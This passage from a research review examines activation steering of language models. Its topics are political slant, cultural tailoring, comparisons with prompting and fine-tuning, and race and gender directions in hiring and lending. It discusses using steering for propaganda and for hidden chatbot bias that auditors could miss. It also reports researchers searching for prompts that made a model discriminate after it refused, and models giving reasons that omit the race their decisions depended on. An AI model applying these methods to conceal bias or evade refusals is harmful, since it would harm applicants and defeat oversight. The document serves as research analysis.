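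The model also invented quotations from real people. The Medicare completion attributed a warning about a tax increase of 20–30% to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, but Tam could find no source for it. Tam considers this the most serious result, because the model picked speakers from the right political camp and gave them plausible things to say. Steering is probably not the only cause, because the model also made up a newspaper byline when Tam removed the partisan component from the activations instead of strengthening it. A propagandist might welcome invented quotations, but fact-checkers can disprove them.

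Steering also changed some answers to questions that were not about politics. For the best places in America to move to, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Des Moines when steered right. Tam found no partisan change in its advice on cars or home energy.

### Questionnaires in 14 languages

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave seven open-weight models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instruction. The test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements to agree or disagree with. It places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

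Larger models in each family were further toward the libertarian left, and most models leaned strongly that way in English. Results varied considerably by language, and in Turkish the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, was on the authoritarian right. Someone who wants conservative text may therefore need to steer the same model harder in English than in Turkish.

The researchers tested steering on only one of the seven models, Llama-3.1-8B. They took 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts, computed the difference between the two groups' average activations, and used it to steer a quarter of the model's attention heads. They used averages instead of probe weights because earlier work on truthfulness had found that averages steer better. Tam's result does not show which method to use, because the direction that best separates two groups of texts may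 not be the one that best changes the text a model generates.

Steering shifted the English answers in the intended direction for all 11 wordings. The same English vectors also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. Gurgurov and colleagues plot these shifts but do not state their average size, so they are hard to compare with other results.

In some languages, steering often stopped the model from giving usable answers. At the strength used for the main English test, steering left in Turkish raised the number of unusable answers from fewer than 1 to about 33 out of 62, and steering right in Romanian raised it from about 3 to 26. In English and Slovenian it stayed below 2. When half the answers are missing, the model's measured position depends on which statements it still answered, so the shift is much weaker evidence that its political views changed.

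Gurgurov and colleagues call their approach lightweight and correctly write that it "does not require full fine-tuning". However, LoRA also avoids full fine-tuning, and they did not compare their approach with a fine-tuned model. They present steering as a way to correct bias but acknowledge that others could use it to promote an ideology without users' knowledge.

### Why one left–right vector mixes concepts

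Many people's political opinions don't fit either of the two standard sets that a left–right vector represents. France's National Front, for example, has a far-right reputation but has supported left-leaning economic policies. A vector computed from texts labeled "left" and "right" will contain whatever mixture of economics, nationalism and religion happened to separate those texts.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, therefore split the axis into four:

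| Dimension | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Global cooperation | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

They had GPT-4o comment on each of 970 news headlines from both sides of the relevant dimension. From these comments they computed separate vectors for eight open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters.

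To see how far the vectors overlapped, they measured the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The cosine also gives the size of the side effect. If u and w are vectors of length 1, then:

shift along w = α × cos(u, w), when steering by αu

At layer 8 of Llama3-8B, one method's vectors for economic equality and civil authority had a cosine similarity of 0.85, even though equality is a left-wing concept and authority a right-wing one. Pushing the activation one unit toward equality would also push it 0.85 units toward authority. If someone wanted text that favors equality and opposes authority, adding one unit of the equality vector and subtracting one unit of the authority vector would shift the activation only 0.15 units in each intended direction, because the two pushes would mostly cancel.

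By layer 28, the cosine had fallen to −0.17, so the two concepts were almost separate. This separation comes late in the model, which makes precise control harder. Hu and colleagues got their best steering results from middle layers, and Kim and colleagues found that steering Llama 2 only from layer 22 onward had almost no effect on slant.

The four dimensions also helped recognize ideology. A single left–right probe did well on statements like those in the training data but got worse on statements from other sources, while separate probes for each dimension remained accurate. This suggests that the single probe had partly learned which opinions happened to go together in its training data.

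Hu and colleagues present their steering results mostly through examples. When asked whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth, Mistral-7B gave an answer that questioned inheritance when steered left with α = 2 and one that called it "fantastic" when steered right at the same strength. At 2.5, the right-leaning answer broke down into repeated phrases such as "believe that" and "agree". The model was also hard to steer on some topics, including healthcare, perhaps because the headlines were mainly American. The examples do not show whether steering along one dimension also changes opinions on the other three, and Hu and colleagues leave combining several vectors to future work.

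Prompting can produce similar side effects. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) studied seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.1. They wrote descriptions of political characters, placed them in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), and had the models answer a 70-item questionnaire in character, without altering activations.

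In a follow-up test, the character descriptions included views on the economy and government authority but did not mention tradition or progress. Each model's score on the tradition–progress axis still varied by 32 to 62 points out of 100 across four characters, compared with 50 to 83 points on the economic axis. The authoritarian right-wing character moved all seven models to the traditional side.

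Even when Bućan and colleagues asked directly for unusual combinations (left-wing economics with traditional values, or free markets with progressive ones), all seven models ended up further from the target than they did with the more common combinations. The average difference was between 6 and 13 points.

Part of this may come from the questionnaire, because some items count toward more than one axis and a respondent can't reach every combination of scores. The researchers could not separate this effect from the models' own tendencies. But Dang and colleagues used a different set of questions, and the value vectors they tested also had strong side effects. Both steering and prompting seem to work better for views that usually go together than for unusual combinations, such as socialism and support for a traditional society.

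### Politics outside the United States

Kim and colleagues tested whether their American probes could place 411 political parties from other countries on a left–right scale. The overall correlation was 0.531, compared with 0.870 for American politicians. It was above 0.9 in New Zealand and Australia and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but weak in some other countries and negative in a few. Where it is negative, the probe tends to put left-wing parties to the right of right-wing ones, so an influence operation could not rely on an American vector there.

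An alternative is to compute a new direction from local data. Nourji tried this with 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004, using scores computed from their votes in much the same way as the American scores. The table shows the correlation for the best attention head in each model.

| Politicians | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
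| US Congresses, 1999–2005 | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

The European results are much weaker than the American ones. The age of the data does not explain the gap, because the results for American politicians from the same years were nearly as strong as those for recent ones. Nourji suggests that members of the European Parliament may appear less often in English training text. Mostly the same attention heads were the most predictive in both settings, so the models may represent American and European politics in partly the same place. However, Nourji did not steer the models, and the European Parliament is still a Western institution.

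The Turkish part of Gurgurov and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing steering outside Western politics, but it used vectors from English texts and a questionnaire that the researchers call Western-centric. It shows that an English vector can change answers written in Turkish, but not that the answers resemble the views of any Turkish party or its voters.

### Use for propaganda

A persuasive article needs a coherent argument, accurate details and a reason for readers to care, while agreeing with a statement on a questionnaire takes one word. The steered texts in these studies are far shorter than a full article. Gurgurov and colleagues and Hu and colleagues limited answers to 100 tokens, roughly 75 words, and the sample statements that Kim and colleagues print are all under 200 words. Small faults, such as a contradiction or a made-up quotation, would probably accumulate in a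 longer text.

A direction that works on one political task may not work as well on another. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, steered a model along directions computed from Congress members' scores. The directions carried over well to detecting political bias in text, but less well to simulating how people vote. Steering also affected liberal and conservative outputs unevenly.

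The evidence is more relevant to social media posts and comments, which are often no longer than the texts in these experiments. A model that reliably sounds conservative on immigration could be useful for writing them even if it can't sustain an essay. None of these studies measured whether such posts would change anyone's mind.

A left–right vector is also limited as a tool for tailoring messages because it shifts tone and position together. Someone who wants conservatives to support a climate law needs a conservative tone and a liberal position. Steering the model to the right moves both, so it may weaken the argument for the law. The nuclear power example avoided this conflict because the law already had support from both parties.

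Kim and colleagues also warn about companies that might build a hidden slant into their AI products. The experiments fit this case better, since chatbot users ask short questions and often get short answers. Tam's example about where to live shows how such a slant could reach people who had not asked about politics.

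## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Steering a model costs very little, but prompting costs even less, and a good prompt produces better text in most direct comparisons. The newest steering methods match or beat prompting on one large benchmark, though they take more work to build than an ordinary steering vector. Fine-tuning has become so cheap that steering saves little money by comparison.

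Some of the experiments on culture and politics compared steering with prompting, but none compared it with fine-tuning, so the evidence comparing all three methods comes from tests on other topics.

### The AxBench ranking

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared ways of making a model work a given concept into its answers. It tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from automatic labels for sparse-autoencoder features, and many are odd. In one training example, the question is what a fixed asset is in finance and the concept is biochemical compounds, so the sample answer compares a fixed asset to a protein.

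A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it addressed the question and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0. A model that keeps mentioning proteins when asked to explain fixed assets, without explaining them, therefore scores 0. For every concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions, then scored the best strength on five other instructions.

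For the prompting test, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept. The trained methods had up to 144 examples per concept, which cost less than $0.00006 each to generate, or under a cent per concept. These are the average scores at layer 20:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Fine-tuning, LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 0.714 | not tested |
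| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Steering, trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Steering, difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Steering, sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |

AxBench groups LoReFT with fine-tuning, although LoReFT trains small edits to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. The difference of averages, which Veselovsky and colleagues and Gurgurov and colleagues used, did poorly. For comparison, unsteered models scored about 0.16 on 50 concepts in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026).

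This ranking is best treated as provisional. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the sparse autoencoders did badly in part because their features had poor labels. They matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a steering strength for each feature. Steering then did about as well as AxBench's LoRA on several of the forums, though still worse than prompting. They also found that the judge gave a concept rating of 0 to some answers that clearly contained the concept.

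The LoRA result depends on the setup as well. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), LoRA scored 0.914 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.64 in the original test. A shift adapter, another small add-on, scored 0.867. AxBench therefore supports the claim that simple steering vectors are weak more strongly than the claim that prompting beats well-tuned fine-tuning.

It's also unclear how far the results apply to cultures. Wu, Arora and colleagues note that their concept labels tend to describe particular words more than broad ideas, and a country's culture is broader. When Khanuja and colleagues tested open-ended writing, steering beat a one-sentence prompt.

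### Methods that narrow the gap

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors on pairs of answers, one with a target concept and one without. Training aimed to make the first answer more likely than the second when the vector was added, and less likely when its direction was removed from the activations. The trained vectors scored 0.892 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.322 for difference-of-averages vectors and 1.075 for prompting.

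How well steering compared with prompting depended heavily on the layer. On Gemma-2-2B at layer 10, the new vectors scored 0.756 and prompting scored 0.698, but on Gemma-2-9B at layer 31, the vectors scored only 0.624 against 1.072 for prompting. Prompting also scored higher on larger models in tests with 100 concepts and longer answers, with 1.486 against 1.230 on Gemma-3-12B and 1.547 against 1.269 on Gemma-3-27B.

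*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to train a vector for each concept. It uses a second network that takes a plain-language description, along with the steered model's activations, and produces a vector. On Gemma-2-9B, this method scored 1.091 on concepts from its training, slightly above prompting's 1.075, but only 0.934 on new concepts, where prompting scored 1.091. The score on new concepts matters more to someone who wants to type in a new audience and get a vector at once. Building the network takes far more computing than training a single vector, because the network is a cut-down copy of the steered model and was trained on about 16,000 concepts.

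The best steering scores come from imitating prompts. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how an instruction changes a model's activations and found that it pushes hard at some tokens and barely at all at others. An ordinary steering vector pushes equally at every token. They therefore let the current activation h set the strength, using trained weights w and b:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

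This method does not steer a token when w·h + b is negative. Applied at every layer, it scored 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.075 for prompting, and 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.731 for prompting. On the smaller model, the answers became noticeably less relevant to the question.

Prompting worked better than steering for some instructions. Gemma-2-9B followed instructions about format, such as dividing an answer into sections, 85.7% of the time when prompted and at most 71.9% when only steered. Some of these instructions contain a number, which a single vector cannot express. Combining prompting and steering worked best, with 93.1% compliance and almost no loss of coherence. In Mistral-7B, the same combination raised compliance from 61.8% to 85.5% but lowered coherence from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

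Heyman and Vandeputte trained their method on text that a model wrote in response to a prompt. In the AxBench tests, a stronger model wrote this text. Someone who can produce such text can already get the desired output by prompting, so the method mainly lets them reproduce a prompt's effect without the prompt.

### Control and quality

AxBench combines control and quality in a single score. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) measured them separately in *Beyond Multiple Choice*. They had 13 open-weight models, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, summarize chats, news articles and scientific papers. They steered the topic, sentiment, reading difficulty and toxicity of the summaries using vectors that were each derived from 100 pairs of texts.

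Steering controlled everything except toxicity, which the models' safety training mostly prevented. But at strengths above 2, quality fell, though less in larger models. The models first invented facts that suited the direction. For example, a summary steered toward positive sentiment might include a happy event that was not in the article. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the direction.

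Steering for sentiment led to more invented facts than steering for reading difficulty, which is more a matter of style. Culture, like sentiment, is mostly a matter of content, so country vectors may also lead to invented facts. Khanuja and colleagues' samples include an Egyptian kite covered in hieroglyphs, which looks like an example.

Prompting hardly affected quality but gave weaker control over small models than steering. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Llama 1B's news summaries averaged −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt to be optimistic. Steering raised the average to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. On larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective.

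Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best trade-off. Shifting sentiment by about 0.5 in Gemma 12B required a steering strength of about 1.5 without a prompt, but only 0.5 with a matching prompt. The combination could also produce coherent toxic text, which steering alone could not do reliably. At high steering strengths, adding a prompt made the damage worse. These results rely on automatic measures of English text, which can miss subtle invented facts.

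These results seem to contradict AxBench, where the same kind of vector did far worse than prompting, but the tasks differ. A text's sentiment can change without changing its subject, whereas AxBench tests whether a model can, for example, bring biochemistry into an answer about finance, and lowers the score for any loss of quality. A political slant, like sentiment, can probably be added without changing the subject.

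Later AxBench results also show the trade-off. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* applied a minimum rating for fluency and relevance. Scores fell sharply once the minimum rose above 1.2 out of 2, especially for the methods with the strongest steering effects.

How much steering damages a model also depends on the direction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method barely affected Llama-3.3-70B's abilities when steering toward compassion, but lowered its MMLU score by 16 points when steering toward honesty, because the method treated neutral text as insufficiently honest and kept correcting it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with sparse autoencoders as "controlled" damage to the model and consider it less useful in products for that reason.

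### Data, skill and price

| | Prompting | Steering vector | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | None | Roughly 70 to 150 examples per concept | From about 70 examples to several thousand |
| Computing to prepare | None | Minutes | Minutes to hours |
| Skill | Clear writing | Programming; choosing a layer and strength | Programming; choosing training settings |
| Access | Any model | Weights | Weights, or a provider that sells fine-tuning |
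| Quality | Little damage | Falls as strength rises | Depends heavily on the settings |
| New audience | Change a sentence | Load another vector | Load another adapter or model |

Preparing a vector is quick. Wu, Yu and colleagues needed 5 to 8 minutes per concept on a high-end processor to train either a vector or a LoRA. AUSteer, a method from *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), takes about 15 minutes and needs no more memory than running the model.

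Finding good steering settings takes longer. Wu, Yu and colleagues tried 72 combinations for each method on the smaller models and 168 on the larger ones. A beginner could skip most of this by copying published settings, but would still have to notice when the steering strength is too high. Braun and colleagues point out that prompting is also more practical for one-off tasks because it doesn't require building a dataset first.

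In 2023, David Rozado fine-tuned a model from OpenAI's GPT family to give right-leaning answers to political questions. A report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, put the computing cost of this model, RightWingGPT, at only $300, which is the best-known early figure for the cost of a partisan model. According to Slashdot's *Researcher Builds RightWingGPT to Highlight Potential Bias in AI Systems*, Rozado used about 5,000 examples. The GPT models were closed, so even then making a partisan model did not require access to weights.

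Fine-tuning has since become cheaper. Cortez's *Building FinOptix-14B* reports a cost of $4.08 for a 14-billion-parameter model that advises companies on their cloud spending, about one-seventieth of Rozado's figure. The comparison is rough because the two projects differ in model, task and probably in what the price includes. Still, an individual can now fine-tune a fairly large open model for about $4, so steering instead would save little money.

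### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to adapt 10,000 customer notices about opening hours and deliveries for 20 countries, with 500 notices for each. It can write a prompt for each country, compute a steering vector for each, or fine-tune a separate model for each. The example uses these assumptions:

- A notice has 300 tokens before and after adaptation, and a country prompt adds 200 tokens to the input.
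- A rented processor costs $2 an hour. It reads 10,000 tokens a second and writes 1,000, handling many notices at once.
- A vector needs 144 examples and 8 minutes of training. A fine-tune needs 5,000 examples, as Rozado's did, and costs $4.08, as Cortez's did. Each example costs $0.00006.
- Staff cost $40 an hour. Writing a prompt takes 15 minutes per country. Vectors and fine-tunes each take 10 hours to set up, plus half an hour per country to adjust.
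- Whatever the method, someone from each country spends an hour checking a sample.

The processor speeds, its price and the working hours are invented, but they are meant to be realistic for a small open model.

| Cost | 20 prompts | 20 vectors | 20 fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | $0 | $0.17 | $6.00 |
| Training | $0 | $5.33 | $81.60 |
| Reading and writing the notices | $1.94 | $1.83 | $1.83 |
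| Staff time for setup | $200 | $800 | $800 |
| Local checking | $800 | $800 | $800 |
| Total | $1,002 | $1,607 | $1,689 |

Staff time makes up about 95% of the total cost of fine-tuning and more than 99% of the cost of prompting and steering. Prompting costs the least because it is quicker to set up. Steering avoids processing the country prompts, but this saves the company only 11 cents over 10,000 notices. At that rate, the company would need about 500,000 notices to recover the cost of computing the vectors, and about 55 million to recover the cost of the extra staff time as well.

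Someone who already has the code and doesn't care about mistakes could skip the staff costs and spend about $2 on prompting, $7 on steering or $89 on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would cost about $13 with small LoRAs that train as quickly as the vectors. Even a poorly funded group could afford any of these, so price is unlikely to decide which method it uses. Local checking, which would catch mistakes such as a Syrian dish in a "Turkish" text, costs far more than the computing.

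### Where each method is strongest

Steering lets a user adjust strength continuously, for instance from 0.5 to 0.6, while it's hard to write a prompt that makes a text exactly 10% more conservative. In Braun and colleagues' tests, sentiment rose steadily with steering strength. Users can also add several vectors together, such as one for a country and one for a reading level. But this works well only if the vectors don't overlap, and the vectors for cultural values and political opinions often do. Steering also takes up no prompt space, which could matter more with long country profiles than it did in the worked example.

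Steering may also be harder for a chatbot's users to undo. Wu, Yu and colleagues used steering or written instructions to stop models from showing 20 habits, such as using emojis or replying in Spanish, while users told the models to ignore the restriction. They scored the answers from 0 to 2 for following the restriction while staying relevant and fluent. On Gemma-3-27B, steering scored 0.734, while a written instruction scored 0.275 when placed before the user's message and 0.135 when placed after it. When users of Gemma-3-12B instead filled the prompt with examples of the forbidden habit, an instruction after the user's message worked about as well as steering. But instructions in that position sometimes leaked into the answer, which can't happen with a steering vector because it contains no text.

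This advantage would help a company that wants to give its chatbot a hidden slant, especially if it also helped the company hide the bias from auditors. It would not help a propagandist who writes posts with a private copy of a model, because no outside user is trying to change the model's instructions.

Prompting needs no expertise or training data, takes only a few words to switch audiences, and works on the stronger closed models. It also tends to gain more than steering as models improve, according to Braun and colleagues. The main weakness of prompting for a misuser is that the model may refuse, unless someone has removed its refusals.

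Fine-tuning best suits someone who wants many texts in one consistent voice and has good examples of it. Unlike a prompt, it can teach a model new material. A fine-tuned model is also easy to share, since the recipient can run it like any other model without knowing about layers or steering strengths.

Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that people could use their steering method to bring out dangerous abilities in open models, but they consider the added risk insignificant compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The prices and benchmark scores support the same judgment for most tailored writing.

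## Directions for race, gender and nationality in hiring decisions

An employer who screens résumés with a language model needs only a yes or no for each candidate, so it hardly matters that steering can degrade long text.

Researchers have mostly used race and gender directions to make decisions fairer, which works well in some models. A few experiments have pushed models toward more biased answers, but none used résumés. Someone who wants to discriminate has simpler tools, and the strongest reason to choose steering instead is that it might be harder to discover.

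### The résumé experiment

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and made versions of each that differed only in the candidate's name and pronouns. These suggested a Black or White man or woman. A model read each version and answered whether to interview the candidate. The race gap is then:

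gap = interview rate for Black candidates − interview rate for White candidates

Every prompt also included one of four differently worded warnings against discrimination, and the results here are averages over all four. In the plain version of the task, the warnings seemed to be enough, and the four open-weight models tested had gaps of about 2 percentage points or less.

The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

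All of these gaps favored Black candidates, and the gender gaps favored women. Deleting Meta's phrases about diversity made little difference. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found a similar pattern across 20 models trained to follow instructions. The models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones.

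Some small models have the opposite bias. Nguyen and Tan (2025) found in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* that Gemma 2B preferred applicants with White or Asian names to those with Black or Latino names in both hiring and university admissions. Llama 3.2 3B selected applicants with Asian names for jobs far more often than those with White names. Someone misusing these directions would have to test which groups a model already favors.

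### Neutralizing the directions

Karvonen and Marks computed their directions from a separate set of invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. At each layer, they took the usual difference of averages, here between two demographic groups. They then divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that highly variable numbers would not dominate, and scaled the result to length 1. If u is this direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it, the correction is:

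h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

Here h·u is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose the group averages lie at 2 and 4, so b is 3. The formula moves activations at 1.9 and 3.8 both to 3 and leaves their components perpendicular to the direction unchanged. An ordinary steering vector would shift both activations by the same amount.

Applying this at every token and layer brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group. The models had preferred candidates linked to the historically Black Howard University and Morehouse College over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The directions came from other texts, so they seem to capture something broader than a list of names.

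The correction had side effects on some models:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Candidates accepted before | Candidates accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The acceptance rates are for the realistic prompts. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes mainly to the removal of bias, but closing a race gap between two groups of equal size changes the average by at most half the gap. Gemma-3 12B's rate rose 13.5 points, which is too much to explain this way, so the correction probably made this model more lenient in general.

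Nguyen and Tan had less success. They trained a search procedure to find a "race subspace", a set of many directions instead of one, which worked best with 500 of Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions. Replacing every applicant's values in this subspace with the average reduced the model's bias by 37–57%. The subspace found for university admissions also reduced bias in hiring, but changing the prompt's format could make the method fail. Nguyen and Tan used smaller models and a different method, so it is hard to tell why their directions carried over less well.

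### Earlier and later work on bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), the best-known early test, steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse-autoencoder features related to social bias and political ideology, at strengths from −20 to 20. The model's MMLU score changed little between −5 and 5, but outside that range it fell sharply for all 29 features.

The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Many of the questions give too little information to answer, so a model that names one of the people is relying on something else, often a stereotype. Turning a feature labeled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't respond especially strongly to texts about age. A feature's label can therefore be a poor guide to the effects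 of steering with it.

Two other features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, lowered bias in all nine BBQ categories. Turning up the multiple-perspectives feature reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%. In a small comparison on political questions, prompting had side effects of similar size.

Later work has made steering against bias more effective, though unevenly. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, in *Shifting Perspectives*, tuned separate vectors for eight kinds of bias. Scores improved by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, the benchmark used for tuning, and by 8.3% and 1% on two others. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, deleted a feature for Black identity from Gemma-2-2B. The share of Black patients in the cocaine abuse cases the model invented fell from 88% to 46%, compared with 64% when a prompt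 warned against stereotypes. On realistic clinical tasks, deleting the feature worked much less reliably.

### Increasing discrimination

Neutralizing a direction shows that it affects decisions, but reversing the method takes more than changing a sign. In the example above, adding 1 to every activation would move the group averages from 2 and 4 to 3 and 5, leaving the groups as far apart as before. Interview rates might rise or fall for everyone, but the gap in those rates would change only if the model responded differently to the same shift for the two groups.

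In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) applied the same steering to every candidate, using Karvonen and Marks's résumés. They computed a direction for expertise from sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years." Steering Gemma-2-2B toward expertise raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering away lowered it to 24.8%. Candidates' race and gender shifted their position along the direction, yet hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. Fuentes and Mueller warn that malicious users could amplify bias by steering, but they did not test this.

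The closest test to hiring that uses a race direction concerns mortgages. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.13% of applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with White-associated names. They then took 32 approved applications with White-associated names and added the average difference between the two groups' activations to the model's activations. At the highest strength, in layers 18 to 24, nearly all of the approvals became denials.

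The push was large, since the average difference is about 1% of the size of an activation and the highest strength multiplied it by 40. A push this large could have damaged the model's judgment, but that is less likely because equally strong pushes in the opposite direction had little effect. The researchers also tested differences between names from the same racial group, which flipped far fewer decisions. This is weaker evidence than it seems because those vectors were much smaller to begin with.

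The effect was also lopsided, because denials rarely became approvals whichever way the researchers steered. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering mainly changed decisions about applicants with Black-associated names. Llama-3.1-8B often stopped giving either of the two permitted answers when steered. The researchers chose which applications to steer, so they did not measure the gap that a complete lending system would produce.

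Ahsan and Wallace had models read summaries of hospital stays and judge whether the patient might become belligerent. Turning up the feature for Black identity raised the share of patients judged to be at risk by 51 percentage points in Gemma-2-2B and 80 in Gemma-2-9B. Turning up a feature for white identity lowered the share by 1 point in Gemma-2-2B and raised it by 9 in Gemma-2-9B.

In *Noise Out, Bias In*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tried to create bias in diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over many passes instead of writing it one token at a time. They varied the steering strength between passes. On BBQ questions whose correct answer was "can't tell", they measured how much more often the model picked a target group than the other group in the question. For LLaDA-8B, this gap rose from 1.8 to 16.7 points with Black people as the target, from −0.2 to 22.3 with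 Arabs, and from −5.5 to 31.8 with old people. With a constant steering strength, the gap reached only 4.6 points when Black people were the target.

These results depend heavily on the target group, the position of its answer option and the model. The attack failed for Asian, Latino and White targets because too many answers became unusable. With Black people as the target, the gap was 39.5 points when the target was option A but averaged 5.3 when it was B or C. In another diffusion model, constant steering worked slightly better than adjustable steering. The method also relied on knowing which answer option named the target group, and résumés have no such options.

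There is less evidence on nationality, and no published experiment appears to have steered a model toward more discrimination by nationality in hiring. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) reports that steering an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model shifted its score on a benchmark's nationality questions by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it did not test whether steering could increase discrimination. The country vectors in earlier sections changed what models wrote about a place, not how they judged people from it.

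The claim that someone could reverse these directions in a hiring system is therefore an inference. It is plausible because models use information about race when deciding, and because steering has increased biased answers in medicine and on BBQ, but a direction may work only one way, fail with a new prompt, or change decisions for everyone. Reversing a direction might also strengthen the preference a model already has, which in the résumé experiment was for Black and female candidates.

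### Rules, instructions and fine-tuning

An employer who wants to reject people from a certain country can filter applications by birthplace or school with a few lines of code and no language model. This always works if the application contains that information.

Writing an instruction is almost as easy, though the model may refuse it. When Tripathy and Buckmann told Gemma to deny mortgages to Black applicants, it declined. They then had a second model search for prompts that would lower approvals for applicants with Black-associated names without mentioning race. The results of its four runs varied widely:

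| Search | Approved, White-associated names | Approved, Black-associated names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 19.6% | 17.8% |

They also fine-tuned the model on 500 pairs of applications, using a LoRA with 5,888 parameters in a single layer. This produced a consistent bias for less than a dollar of computing. Unlike the steering experiment, the prompts and the fine-tune were the same for every applicant and still created a gap. For someone who only wants a discriminatory result, steering is neither the cheapest nor the most dependable method.

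### Whether steering hides the bias

A filter or an instruction leaves evidence that an investigator can read. Steering, as Hashmi and colleagues point out, changes neither the weights nor the prompt, so auditing either one won't reveal the bias. The bias is in the steering vector, which is stored in other software.

The model's explanations may not reveal the steering. When Ahsan and Wallace steered models with the feature for Black identity, none of the reasons the models gave for their predictions mentioned race, although the prompt had made them state the patient's race first. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a method for finding biases that models don't mention in hiring, lending and university admissions decisions.

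Models leave race out of their stated reasons even without steering. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model never mentioned either in its reasoning. In one case, it recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" because her technical skills would transfer from government work to the private sector. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a system is fair, whether or not it has been steered.

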